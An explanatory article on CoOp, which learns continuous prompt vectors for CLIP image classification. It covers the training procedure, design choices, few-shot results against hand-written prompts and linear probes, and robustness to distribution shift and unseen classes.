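# CoOp: learning prompts for vision-language models

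## How CLIP uses a prompt and how CoOp trains one

CoOp, short for Context Optimization, adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a new image classification task using a handful of labelled images. CLIP recognises a class from a short description, or prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", which people normally write by hand. CoOp keeps the class name and replaces the other words with trainable vectors. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, which the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published in 2022. Researchers who train prompts for vision-language models (models that handle images and text together) still build on CoOp and compare their own methods with it.

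### CLIP and zero-shot classification

OpenAI presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The model has two encoders. The image encoder, which can be a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 or a vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, turns a picture into a vector. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs. Within each batch of pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between an image and its own text and lowered it between that image and all the other texts. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.)

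CoOp works on the text side of CLIP. CLIP splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152, and adds a marker at the start and another at the end. A prompt can hold at most 77 tokens. CLIP then uses a lookup table to replace each token with its word embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and feeds these embeddings into a Transformer. It normalises the Transformer's output at the end marker and applies a linear projection to get the vector for the whole sentence.

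To classify an image, CLIP needs no training images from the task. The user writes one prompt per class, the text encoder turns the prompts into vectors w_1 to w_K for the K classes, and the image encoder turns the image x into a vector f. The probability of class i is then

p(y = i | x) = exp(cos(w_i, f)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_j, f)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all K classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. This use of CLIP is zero-shot classification. CLIP learned the temperature τ in its original training, and the smaller τ is, the more a small difference in cosine changes the probabilities. The code that accompanies OpenAI's *CLIP* multiplies the cosine similarities by 100, which is equivalent to τ = 0.01. In one of its examples, CLIP classifies a small photograph using 100 class names, each preceded by "a photo of a". "Snake" gets 65.31% and "turtle" 12.29%, which by the formula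 means their cosines differ by only about 0.017.

That sensitivity is why the wording of a prompt matters so much. Every word goes through the text encoder and shifts w_i a little, which can be enough to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "a" before the class name, changing "a photo of [CLASS]." to "a photo of a [CLASS].", raised accuracy from 80.81% to 86.29% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Words about the task can make a larger difference. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, "a photo of a [CLASS]." gives 24.17% and "a satellite photo of [CLASS]." gives 37.46%, while adding "centered" before "satellite" adds only another 0.1 point. The sizes of these effects seem hard to predict, so in practice people try wordings against a held-out set of labelled images, which takes time and may not find the best wording.

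### Continuous prompts in language models

Researchers working on language models had run into the same problem. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) tested how well BERT, a language model, could complete statements of fact, such as where a person was born. Earlier methods had searched the vocabulary for the words that produced the most correct answers. One search, for a prompt about citizenship, had returned a string containing "badminton pieces internationally representing", so it was already doubtful that using real words kept prompts readable. Zhong and colleagues considered the restriction to real words artificial. A language model converts each token to a vector before processing it, so they trained the vectors directly by gradient descent and left the model unchanged. Accuracy on LAMA, a benchmark of factual recall, rose from 42.2% with the word search to 48.6%.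 CoOp uses the same notation for its vectors, [V]_1, [V]_2 and so on.

Such a prompt is generally called a continuous or soft prompt. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting in language models, describes it as removing the requirement that a template's embeddings be those of natural-language words. Two other groups had published versions of the idea by the spring of 2021. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained a short sequence of vectors for text generation, with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, added vectors only at the input and found that this matched training the whole model on a language model with 11 billion parameters.

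Zhou and colleagues credit all three and apply the approach to image recognition. A language model takes in text and produces text, so a prompt succeeds if the model produces the right word, whereas CLIP scores how well a text matches an image. The prompt goes into only CLIP's text encoder, so the training signal comes from comparing that encoder's output with images.

### Training the context vectors

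In its basic form, the CoOp prompt is

[V]_1 [V]_2 … [V]_M [CLASS]

Each [V]_m is a context vector of 512 numbers, the same size as a word embedding, so the text encoder can process it in place of one. [CLASS] is the embedding of the class name, or several embeddings if the name has several tokens. The user chooses M, the number of context vectors, before training. All classes share the same context vectors, so the prompts for "cat" and "dog" differ only in the name at the end. Zhou and colleagues call this unified context.

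A training step then goes as follows.

1. Put the current context vectors in front of every class name, which gives K prompts.
2. Run the K prompts through the text encoder to get w_1 to w_K.
3. Run a labelled training image through the image encoder to get f.
4. Compute the class probabilities with the same formula as in zero-shot classification, and from them the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class.
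5. Calculate how the loss would change with each number in the context vectors, working back from the loss through the cosines and the text encoder, and move the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers it.

Both encoders stay frozen throughout training. The gradient (the list of rates of change in step 5) passes through the text encoder's weights without changing them. Those weights determine which changes in a context vector affect w_i, and Zhou and colleagues see this as the way the prompt draws on what CLIP already learned. After training, the class vectors are fixed and can be computed in one pass through the text encoder. Classifying each new image then takes no more computation than in zero-shot CLIP.

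CoOp trains only 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers with four context vectors, and 8,192 with sixteen. Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning*, point out that this lets someone with many tasks keep a single copy of CLIP, store one small prompt per task and select the right one when an image comes in.

Zhou and colleagues draw the vectors' starting values from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. They train with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the vectors after each small batch of images. The normal learning rate (step size) is initially 0.002 and falls along a cosine curve. For the first epoch, or pass through the training images, they hold the rate at 0.00001 because they saw gradients explode at that stage. They train for 200 epochs with 8 or 16 shots (labelled images per class),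 100 with 2 or 4 shots, and 50 with a single shot. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gets 50 epochs in every case. Their default image encoder is ResNet-50, and they report averages over three runs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two classes, τ is 0.01, and the image shows a cat. With the context vectors at their starting values, the image has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the "cat" prompt and 0.25 with the "dog" prompt. Dividing by τ gives scores of 24 and 25, so the classifier would answer "dog". The probability of "cat" is e^24 / (e^24 + e^25), which is 0.27, and the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

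The gradient tells which way to go. Write t_i for the target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. For the cross-entropy loss with this formula, the rate at which the loss changes with the cosine of class i is

(p_i − t_i)/τ

The gradient is (0.27 − 1)/0.01 = −73 for the "cat" cosine and (0.73 − 0)/0.01 = +73 for the "dog" cosine, so raising the first or lowering the second reduces the loss. Increasing the cat cosine alone by 0.001 would reduce the loss by about 0.07. Dividing by τ multiplies every gradient by 100, which may partly explain why training needs a low learning rate in the first epoch.

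Training cannot set the two cosines directly, though. It can only change the context vectors, and with unified context the same vectors feed into both prompts. The gradient for a context vector adds up the contributions of all classes:

Σ_i (p_i − t_i)/τ × (rate of change of cos(w_i, f) with that vector)

A step may raise both the cat and dog cosines, and it helps only to the extent that it raises the cat cosine more. Over many images, the vectors move towards a context that separates the classes in general. Suppose that after training, this image has a cat cosine of 0.27 and a dog cosine of 0.24. The scores are then 27 and 24, the probability of "cat" is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The gradient on the cat cosine has shrunk from −73 to about −5, so an image that the prompt already classifies well has little further influence on the prompt.

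### Length, position and starting values

A user of CoOp has to decide how many context vectors to train, where to put the class name and what values to start from. Zhou and colleagues tested all three choices on 11 datasets, with 16 labeled images per class.

Adding vectors improves average accuracy slightly. With the class name at the end, it is 72.65% for 4 vectors, 73.20% for 8 and 73.42% for 16. Most of the gain comes from two datasets that require fine distinctions. Going from 4 vectors to 16 adds 4.0 points on StanfordCars (car models) and 2.8 on FGVCAircraft (aircraft models), but it lowers accuracy by 1.9 points on Food101 (dishes) and 0.4 on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues don't name a best length, since shorter prompts also work better on images unlike the training images. Results for language models look similar. Lester and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 150 and got only marginal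 gains beyond 20.

Some evidence also suggests that 16 separate vectors are more than the task needs. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues, 2026) kept 16 positions in the prompt but made each context vector a mixture of just four underlying vectors. Training the four vectors and the mixing weights takes 2,112 numbers instead of 8,192. Choosing the weights at random and leaving them untrained reduces this to 2,048, the same as an ordinary four-vector prompt. Across seven datasets and two image encoders, the compressed prompts matched or beat standard CoOp, and leaving the mixing weights untrained lowered scores by at most a few tenths of a point. Prompt length can therefore be varied separately from the number of trained values, and the small advantage of 16 vectors over 4 in the original tests may have more to do with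 length.

The class name can also go in the middle, with half of the context vectors before it and half after:

[V]_1 … [V]_{M/2} [CLASS] [V]_{M/2+1} … [V]_M

Putting the class name in the middle of the learned vectors could make the prompt more flexible. Good hand-written prompts often continue past the name, as in "a photo of a [CLASS], a type of flower.", and vectors after the name could add the same kind of detail, or act like a full stop and end the sentence early. The position makes little difference to accuracy. With 16 vectors, the middle position averages 73.35% and the end position 73.42%, and with 8 the middle is ahead by 0.04 points. Changing the random seed can produce larger gaps than these, as three runs on Caltech101 that differed only in the seed ranged from 91.81% to 92.17%. CoOp puts the name at the end by default, and there seems to be no reason to do otherwise.

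The vectors can start as random numbers or as the embeddings of "a photo of a", which fill four vectors. With 16 shots, both versions average 72.65%, and Zhou and colleagues recommend the random start because it is simpler. The tie is slightly surprising given earlier work. Zhong and colleagues got consistently better accuracy in language models by starting from a hand-written prompt, though the gain over their best random start was only half a point. Lester and colleagues saw large differences between starting points in small models, which disappeared in their largest one. Li and Liang found that a continuous prompt depends more on its starting values when data are scarce, so the tie may not hold with one or two shots, since 16 is the most training examples per class that the paper tests.

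*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same authors, runs CoOp with a different setup, using 4 vectors that start from "a photo of a". When comparing CoOp figures across papers, it helps to check which of the two configurations they come from.

### One context for all classes, or one for each

The last choice, which has the largest effect, is whether all classes share one set of context vectors or each class has its own, which Zhou and colleagues call class-specific context. Class-specific context lets the prompts for two aircraft models differ in more than the name. It also multiplies the number of values to train by the number of classes. With 16 vectors per class, CoOp trains 81,920 values for the 10 classes of EuroSAT and about 8.2 million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

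On average, unified context is better than class-specific context at every number of shots. The gap in mean accuracy over the 11 datasets is 14.7 points with one shot, 6.7 with four, 4.0 with eight and 2.0 with sixteen. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of class-specific context below 8 shots to the number of values to train, and the gradient shows why this matters. Every training image adjusts the same 8,192 numbers in unified context. Class-specific context has 8,192 numbers for each class, and the gradient for the vectors of class i contains only the term for class i instead of the sum over classes. With one shot, only one image trains those vectors to raise the cosine for class i, and the images of other classes only train them to lower it.

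Zhou and colleagues recommend unified context for general objects, scenes, actions, pets and food. They prefer class-specific context for StanfordCars, Flowers102 (flower species), FGVCAircraft, EuroSAT and DTD (textures), particularly at 16 shots. Their accuracy figures support this preference on only some of these five datasets. The table gives the figures for 16 context vectors with the class name at the end, and includes ImageNet for comparison.

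| Dataset | Classes | Unified, 4 shots | Class-specific, 4 shots | Unified, 16 shots | Class-specific, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 100 | 21.87% | 22.90% | 31.26% | 36.93% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 86.20% | 87.10% | 94.51% | 95.59% |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 70.18% | 70.45% | 83.53% | 84.55% |
| DTD | 47 | 53.49% | 49.96% | 63.58% | 62.87% |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 62.62% | 53.33% | 73.36% | 72.20% |
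| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.99% | 44.93% | 62.95% | 54.57% |

Class-specific context is clearly better on aircraft and about one point better on flowers and satellite images. It is already slightly ahead on these three with four shots, so the rule that it needs eight has exceptions. On textures and cars it is still behind with sixteen shots, but it is catching up quickly and might well overtake with more images. It is unclear why aircraft gain the most. The name of an aircraft model may give CLIP's text encoder little information about what the aircraft looks like, so a class-specific context has more to add.

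Another drawback of class-specific context is that, however many shots it is trained on, it has no vectors for classes absent from training, whereas a unified context can go in front of any class name. Zhou and colleagues left the class-specific version out of their 2022 experiments for this reason. Georgakilas and colleagues and Tonoy and colleagues also use the unified form.

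## How much accuracy CoOp adds with a few labelled images

Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 public datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate CLIP. ImageNet and Caltech101 contain general objects. OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds), StanfordCars, Flowers102, Food101 and FGVCAircraft require fine distinctions within one category. The other four are SUN397 (scenes), UCF101 (human actions, with the middle frame of each video as the image), DTD (textures) and EuroSAT (satellite images).

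CoOp learns prompts from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class (shots) and is tested on each dataset's full test set. The test sets range from 1,692 images (DTD) to 50,000 (ImageNet). With 16 shots, CoOp learns the EuroSAT prompt from 160 of the 13,500 training images. The main results are averages over three runs with ResNet-50 and 16 context vectors.

The baseline is zero-shot CLIP with a prompt suited to each dataset, such as "a photo of a [CLASS], a type of pet." for OxfordPets or "[CLASS] texture." for DTD. This baseline is more accurate than CLIP with a generic prompt, by about 13 points on EuroSAT.

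### Gains over hand-written prompts

With 16 shots, CoOp beats the hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average, but the gain varies a lot between datasets. It is over 45 points on EuroSAT (about 60 if measured against the generic prompt) and over 20 on DTD. Flowers102, StanfordCars, FGVCAircraft, SUN397 and UCF101 each gain more than 10. ImageNet gains 4.77, OxfordPets gains little, and Food101 loses accuracy. Excluding EuroSAT lowers the average gain to between 11 and 12 points across the other ten datasets.

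CoOp seems to help most on datasets where CLIP does poorly with hand-written prompts. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024), which proposes another way to adapt CLIP, gives EuroSAT and FGVCAircraft as examples of data that were scarce in CLIP's original training. Hand-written prompts already do well on pets and food, so CoOp has less room to improve accuracy there.

Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that CoOp needs only one or two shots to beat hand-written prompts, but two is the safer figure. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector* retested CoOp with ResNet-50 on the same 11 datasets, averaging over ten random draws of the training images. Zero-shot CLIP scored 58.89%, CoOp with one shot 59.62% and CoOp with two shots 63.80%. The one-shot gain of 0.7 points is much smaller than the standard deviation of 3.1 points, so a user with a single image per class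 could easily get lower accuracy than with zero-shot CLIP.

### The loss on Food101

Food101 is the only dataset on which CoOp does worse than the hand-written prompt with 16 shots, and the linear probe loses accuracy there too. Zhou and colleagues blame the training images, which Food101's creators describe as having "intense colors and sometimes wrong labels". They conclude that CoOp is sensitive to noisy labels. They also note that accuracy on both Food101 and OxfordPets stops improving as shots are added, which looks to them like overfitting. They suggest stronger regularisation, such as a higher weight decay, which keeps the trained values small.

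Later work casts doubt on the noise explanation. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that few-shot prompt tuning of CLIP is highly robust to wrong labels. They attribute this partly to what CLIP learned about images and text in pretraining, and partly to the fixed class names, which reduce the gradients from mislabelled images. With unified context, for example, if a photo of ramen is labelled "pho", training can raise its "pho" score only by changing vectors that the prompts for the other 100 dishes also use. Training on the correctly labelled images counteracts changes that make their predictions worse. Wu and colleagues also trained prompts on CLIP's own zero-shot predictions, errors included, and accuracy still rose significantly.

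*NLPrompt* (2024) is more cautious. It cites earlier evidence that prompt tuning withstands noisy labels better than adapter tuning, which trains small extra layers on top of CLIP's encoders. But it still treats noise as a problem, and proposes a different training loss and a way to clean the data.

Wrong labels may therefore reduce CoOp's accuracy on Food101, but they may not be the main cause. Accuracy also stopped improving on OxfordPets, where Zhou and colleagues report no problem with the labels, so overfitting could explain part of the loss. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) reports a gain on Food101 with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, where CoOp reached 80.5% with 8 shots, against 78.9% for zero-shot CLIP. Because the encoder is different, this result can't establish what went wrong with ResNet-50, but it does show that CoOp can learn a useful prompt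 from Food101's images.

### Rival methods in the original paper

The main baseline in the CoOp paper is the linear probe, which learns a set of weights for each class from the image encoder's output and does not use the class names. On average it needs more than 4 shots to match zero-shot CLIP, and it is furthest behind CoOp with one or two shots. It does about as well as CoOp on DTD, EuroSAT, Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft, although CoOp with class-specific context beats it on all four.

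Comparing CoOp with a prompt ensemble, which needs no labelled images from the user, is a fairer test of whether training is worthwhile. OpenAI had already tuned a set of prompts for ImageNet, including "a bad photo of the [CLASS]." and "a origami [CLASS]." With ResNet-50, an ensemble of these prompts reaches 60.41% accuracy, against 58.18% for a single hand-written prompt and 62.95% for CoOp with 16 shots. The ensemble provides nearly half of CoOp's gain without training. With the other three image encoders, CoOp's lead over the ensemble is larger, between 3.1 and 4.1 points. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on ImageNet.

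They also compared CoOp with other ways of training parts of CLIP, again on ImageNet with 16 shots and ResNet-50.

| Method | Accuracy | Difference from zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.18% | – |
| Linear probe | 55.87% | −2.31 |
| Fine-tuning the image encoder | 18.28% | −39.90 |
| Training a transformation layer on the text encoder's output | 58.86% | +0.68 |
| Training a bias added to the text encoder's output | 60.93% | +2.75 |
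| CoOp | 62.95% | +4.77 |

The transformation layer and the bias both adjust the class vectors after they leave the text encoder. CoOp changes the encoder's input, so its gradients have to pass through the encoder, and it beats the bias by two points. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that those gradients carry more useful information, which seems reasonable, though it rests on a single dataset. The 18.28% is much stranger, because training on 16,000 relevant images destroyed most of the accuracy the model started with. This suggests that something went wrong in the training itself.

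### Validation data and better linear probes

Few-shot methods usually have settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. Researchers tend to choose these by trying several values on a validation set of labelled images held back from training. The validation labels don't count as shots, so a "16-shot" result may depend on far more than 16 labelled images per class. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*. They say the test procedure that later papers took from CoOp "quietly assumes labelled data beyond the K shots".

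The extra labels in a validation set can matter more than the choice of method. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's image vectors and combines its scores with CLIP's zero-shot scores. With two shots, it averages 70.2% accuracy if the mixing weight is tuned on a validation set and 57.8% if the weight stays at its default. A rule that estimates the weight from the two training images per class gets 64.6%. With 16 shots, the gap between this rule and the validated version shrinks to about half a point.

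It is less clear how far the objection applies to CoOp itself. Zhou and colleagues list validation splits for ten of the 11 datasets (all except ImageNet), ranging from 736 images for OxfordPets to 20,200 for Food101. They don't say whether the main experiments used these splits, though for an additional benchmark in the appendix they say they kept the version of the prompt with the best validation accuracy. The reported training settings suggest little tuning for individual datasets, since the learning rate is always the same and the number of epochs depends only on the number of shots, except on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues must still have chosen these shared settings somehow, but CoOp is probably less exposed to the objection than methods that tune a setting for every dataset.

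The retest in *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector* supports this. It used no more validation images per class than training images, and with 16 shots CoOp still averaged 74.06%, slightly above the 73.42% in the original paper.

CoOp's advantage over the linear probe has held up less well. Two groups published improved probes in 2024. LP++, by Huang and colleagues, combines trained weights for each class with the class's text vector, and calculates its step sizes from the data, so no learning-rate search is needed. CLAP, by Silva-Rodriguez and colleagues, keeps each class's weights close to its text vector, more strongly for some classes than for others, and needs no validation set. The table shows average accuracy on the 11 datasets with ResNet-50, as reported in *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector*. Zero-shot CLIP scores 58.89% on the same datasets.

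| Method | Validation set | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Small | 36.10% | 46.99% | 56.72% | 64.66% | 70.56% |
| CoOp | Small | 59.62% | 63.80% | 67.23% | 71.30% | 74.06% |
| LP++ | Small | 63.43% | 66.20% | 69.16% | 72.04% | 74.42% |
| CLAP | None | 62.79% | 66.07% | 69.13% | 72.08% | 74.57% |

As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the plain linear probe overtakes zero-shot CLIP only between 4 and 8 shots. But both improved probes beat CoOp at every number of shots. They lead by 3 to 4 points with one shot. With 16 shots they lead by half a point or less, which is within the variation between random draws. The CLAP figures come from a different set of experiments than the other three rows, so small differences between CLAP and LP++ mean little.

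Li and colleagues reimplemented both probes and tested them without validation data on ten datasets and five image encoders. They did not test CoOp and they split the datasets differently, so their results can't be compared directly with CoOp's, but they help explain why the original probe was so weak. With one image per class, CLAP averages 69.0% accuracy and LP++ 66.6%, both above zero-shot CLIP's 64.8%. A classifier that ignores the text and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average image vector gets only 40.9%. One image per class is too little to build a good classifier from images alone, but it can improve one that already uses the text.

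The plain probe in the CoOp paper started without such a description, so its poor results with few shots reflect the loss of the class names more than a weakness of linear classifiers. CoOp keeps the names, which may account for much of its advantage over the plain probe.

### Fine-tuning all of CLIP

Mrabah and colleagues argue that when fine-tuning all of CLIP on a few images fails, the cause is often the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Many researchers had come to believe that such fine-tuning must fail because the model has too many parameters and overfits. They cite the CoOp paper's conclusion about fine-tuning the image encoder as one source of this belief. To test their argument, Mrabah and colleagues trained both of CLIP's encoders on the same 11 datasets, with three vision transformers as image encoders. Every run used 30 epochs, batches of 64 images and a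 learning rate of 0.0001.

Full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had higher average accuracy than CoOp for every image encoder and number of shots. With ViT-B/32 and one shot, full fine-tuning averaged 67.7% and CoOp 63.4%, compared with 60.2% for zero-shot CLIP. With 8 shots, the averages were 75.8% and 72.1%, and full fine-tuning was ahead on all 11 datasets, by between 0.3 points on Food101 and 12.7 on EuroSAT, where CoOp's gains were largest.

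When the same training uses Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, accuracy with ViT-B/32 drops to 8.8% with one shot and reaches only 35.0% with 16. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides its steps by the square root of that average. Mrabah and colleagues found that training on only a few images makes these averages too small, so the steps become too large. In one-shot tests on three datasets, Adam's first update was between 82 and 213 times the size of SGD's.

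Lowering Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched SGD's raised Adam's mean accuracy across six datasets from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. So Adam can work if its early steps are small enough, and its collapse was partly due to using the same learning rate for both optimizers.

This may explain the 18.28% in the CoOp paper. With Adam and 16 shots on ImageNet, Mrabah and colleagues' three models reached between 31.9% and 39.7%, also far below zero-shot CLIP. But Zhou and colleagues don't give the optimizer or learning rate they used to get 18.28%. They also trained only the image encoder, a ResNet-50, which Mrabah and colleagues didn't test.

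Other evidence on ResNet-50 is less favourable to full fine-tuning. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector* fine-tunes the whole image encoder at a learning rate of 0.00001 and reports average accuracies of 46.09% with one shot and 67.74% with 16, both well below CoOp. Fine-tuning only the encoder's final projection matrix, with a penalty for moving far from its original values, gives 76.50% with 16 shots, 2.4 points more than CoOp. It is unclear whether using SGD or training both encoders would improve full fine-tuning on ResNet-50.

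CoOp can take longer to train than full fine-tuning. In Mrabah and colleagues' timings, CoOp took 1 hour 18 minutes and full fine-tuning with SGD took 20 minutes. CoOp trains few parameters, but each step still has to send gradients back through the text encoder. CoOp clearly needs less storage. A prompt of 16 context vectors takes about 32 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, whereas the main weight matrices of a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 take 468 megabytes for each task.

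## Testing a learned prompt on altered images and unseen classes

The gains in the previous section were measured on test images of the same kind, and in the same classes, as the training images. Users often also need a prompt to work on different kinds of images, such as drawings of the same objects instead of photographs, or on classes for which they have no training images. Researchers test these two cases separately, and CoOp does much better on altered images than on unseen classes.

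### The same classes in altered images

Zhou and colleagues trained a prompt on ImageNet with 16 shots and then used it, unchanged, on four other datasets whose classes all come from ImageNet:

- ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs, which its creators collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 real photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier gets wrong.
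- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

The table gives accuracy for two of the four image encoders in the paper. The single prompt is "a photo of a [CLASS]." The ensemble rows come from *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022), which tested a set of 80 hand-written prompts from OpenAI on the same images. The last column is the mean over the four altered datasets.

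| Encoder | Method | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Single prompt | 58.18% | 51.34% | 33.32% | 21.65% | 56.00% | 40.58% |
| ResNet-50 | Prompt ensemble | 59.81% | 52.91% | 35.48% | 23.24% | 60.72% | 43.09% |
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 55.87% | 45.97% | 19.07% | 12.74% | 34.86% | 28.16% |
| ResNet-50 | CoOp, 16 vectors | 62.95% | 55.11% | 32.74% | 22.12% | 54.96% | 41.23% |
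| ResNet-50 | CoOp, 4 vectors | 63.33% | 55.40% | 34.67% | 23.06% | 56.60% | 42.43% |
| ViT-B/16 | Single prompt | 66.73% | 60.83% | 46.15% | 47.77% | 73.96% | 57.18% |
| ViT-B/16 | Prompt ensemble | 68.34% | 61.88% | 48.24% | 49.89% | 77.65% | 59.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 65.85% | 56.26% | 34.77% | 35.68% | 58.43% | 46.29% |
| ViT-B/16 | CoOp, 16 vectors | 71.92% | 64.18% | 46.71% | 48.41% | 74.32% | 58.41% |
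| ViT-B/16 | CoOp, 4 vectors | 71.73% | 64.56% | 47.89% | 49.93% | 75.14% | 59.38% |

Across four encoders and four datasets, CoOp scores higher than the single prompt in 15 of 16 comparisons with 4 context vectors and in 11 with 16 vectors. Zhou and colleagues think shorter prompts do better here because they have fewer values to overfit. The linear probe does far worse than either version, averaging more than 10 points below the single prompt. It was therefore reasonable to fear that training on ImageNet would harm CLIP on other images, but CoOp mostly avoids this harm.

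Zhou and colleagues write that CoOp has "much stronger robustness" than zero-shot CLIP. Whether that is true depends on what robustness means. If it means accuracy on the altered images, CoOp beats the single prompt by only 1.4 to 2.2 points on average with 4 vectors. Most of that gain comes from ImageNetV2, the dataset most like ImageNet. On the other three datasets, the average gain is 0.7 to 1.7 points, depending on the encoder.

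CoOp is less robust than the single prompt if robustness means losing little accuracy when the images change. With ResNet-50, the single prompt scores 17.6 points lower on the altered images than on ImageNet, and CoOp with 4 vectors scores 20.9 points lower. CoOp's drop is also larger with the other three encoders, by 2.5 to 2.9 points. CoOp scores 4 to 5 points higher than the single prompt on ImageNet but keeps less than half of that gain on the altered images.

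These averages include ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Choosing among 200 names is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the drop in accuracy from ImageNet partly reflects this difference in difficulty. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch keep all 1,000 classes, and on both, CoOp's accuracy drops more than the single prompt's with every encoder.

CoOp does less well against the ensemble than against the single prompt. It beats the ensemble on ImageNet itself, but its average under distribution shift is slightly lower. With ResNet-50, the ensemble averages 43.09% and CoOp 42.43%, and CoOp leads only on ImageNetV2. With ViT-B/16, Shu and colleagues give 59.42% for the ensemble and 59.28% for the 2022 version of CoOp, which starts from "a photo of a". CoOp again leads only on ImageNetV2, although the original version, shown in the table, is also level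 with the ensemble on ImageNet-A. The ensemble's largest lead is on ImageNet-R, perhaps because some of its prompts, such as "a origami [CLASS].", describe renditions of an object. CoOp needed 16,000 labelled images for these results, while the ensemble needed none from the user.

A CoOp prompt can still be a good starting point for further tuning. Shu and colleagues' own method adjusts the prompt separately for every test image, without labels. It makes 63 randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image, keeps the 10% of views on which CLIP is most confident, and takes one training step that makes the average prediction over those views more confident. With ViT-B/16, average accuracy on the four altered datasets is 60.81% when the method starts from "a photo of a" and 62.83% when it starts from CoOp's prompt. The method requires backpropagation through the text encoder for each image.

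CoOp's best results under distribution shift come from DOSCO-2k, a benchmark that changes an object's surroundings instead of the picture's style. It has seven datasets, each with 1,600 training images. CoOp beats zero-shot CLIP in 27 of 28 comparisons, and its average lead ranges from 3.8 points with ResNet-50 to 6.1 with ViT-B/16. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy on images with familiar surroundings, so it is unclear how much of this lead comes from learning the task and how much from resisting the shift.

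### Classes left out of training

In all of these tests, the prompt was trained on images of every class. In their 2022 follow-up, *Conditional Prompt Learning*, Zhou and colleagues also tested prompts on classes left out of training. They split the classes in each of the 11 datasets in half, trained a prompt on 16 images of each class in one half (the base classes), and tested it on each half separately. For the other half (the new classes), they put the trained context vectors in front of class names not used in training. All the experiments used ViT-B/16.

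They summarise the two accuracies, B for base and N for new, by their harmonic mean:

H = 2 × B × N / (B + N)

The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever the two accuracies differ, so high accuracy on one half of the classes can't fully make up for low accuracy on the other. CoOp averages 82.69% on base classes and 63.22% on new ones, while zero-shot CLIP averages 69.34% and 74.22%. CoOp's ordinary average is 1.2 points higher, but the harmonic means are nearly equal, at 71.66% for CoOp and 71.70% for CLIP.

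The two halves are not equally hard, as CLIP's scores show, so it is more useful to compare CoOp with CLIP on the same new classes. CoOp scores lower than CLIP on all 11 datasets. The table shows six of them and also includes CoCoOp, the method the follow-up paper proposes.

| Dataset | CLIP, base | CLIP, new | CoOp, base | CoOp, new | CoCoOp, base | CoCoOp, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.43% | 68.14% | 76.47% | 67.88% | 75.98% | 70.43% |
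| Food101 | 90.10% | 91.22% | 88.33% | 82.26% | 90.70% | 91.29% |
| FGVCAircraft | 27.19% | 36.29% | 40.44% | 22.30% | 33.41% | 23.71% |
| DTD | 53.24% | 59.90% | 79.44% | 41.18% | 77.01% | 56.00% |
| EuroSAT | 56.48% | 64.05% | 92.19% | 54.74% | 87.49% | 60.04% |
| UCF101 | 70.53% | 77.50% | 84.69% | 56.05% | 82.33% | 73.45% |
| Mean of all 11 | 69.34% | 74.22% | 82.69% | 63.22% | 80.47% | 71.69% |

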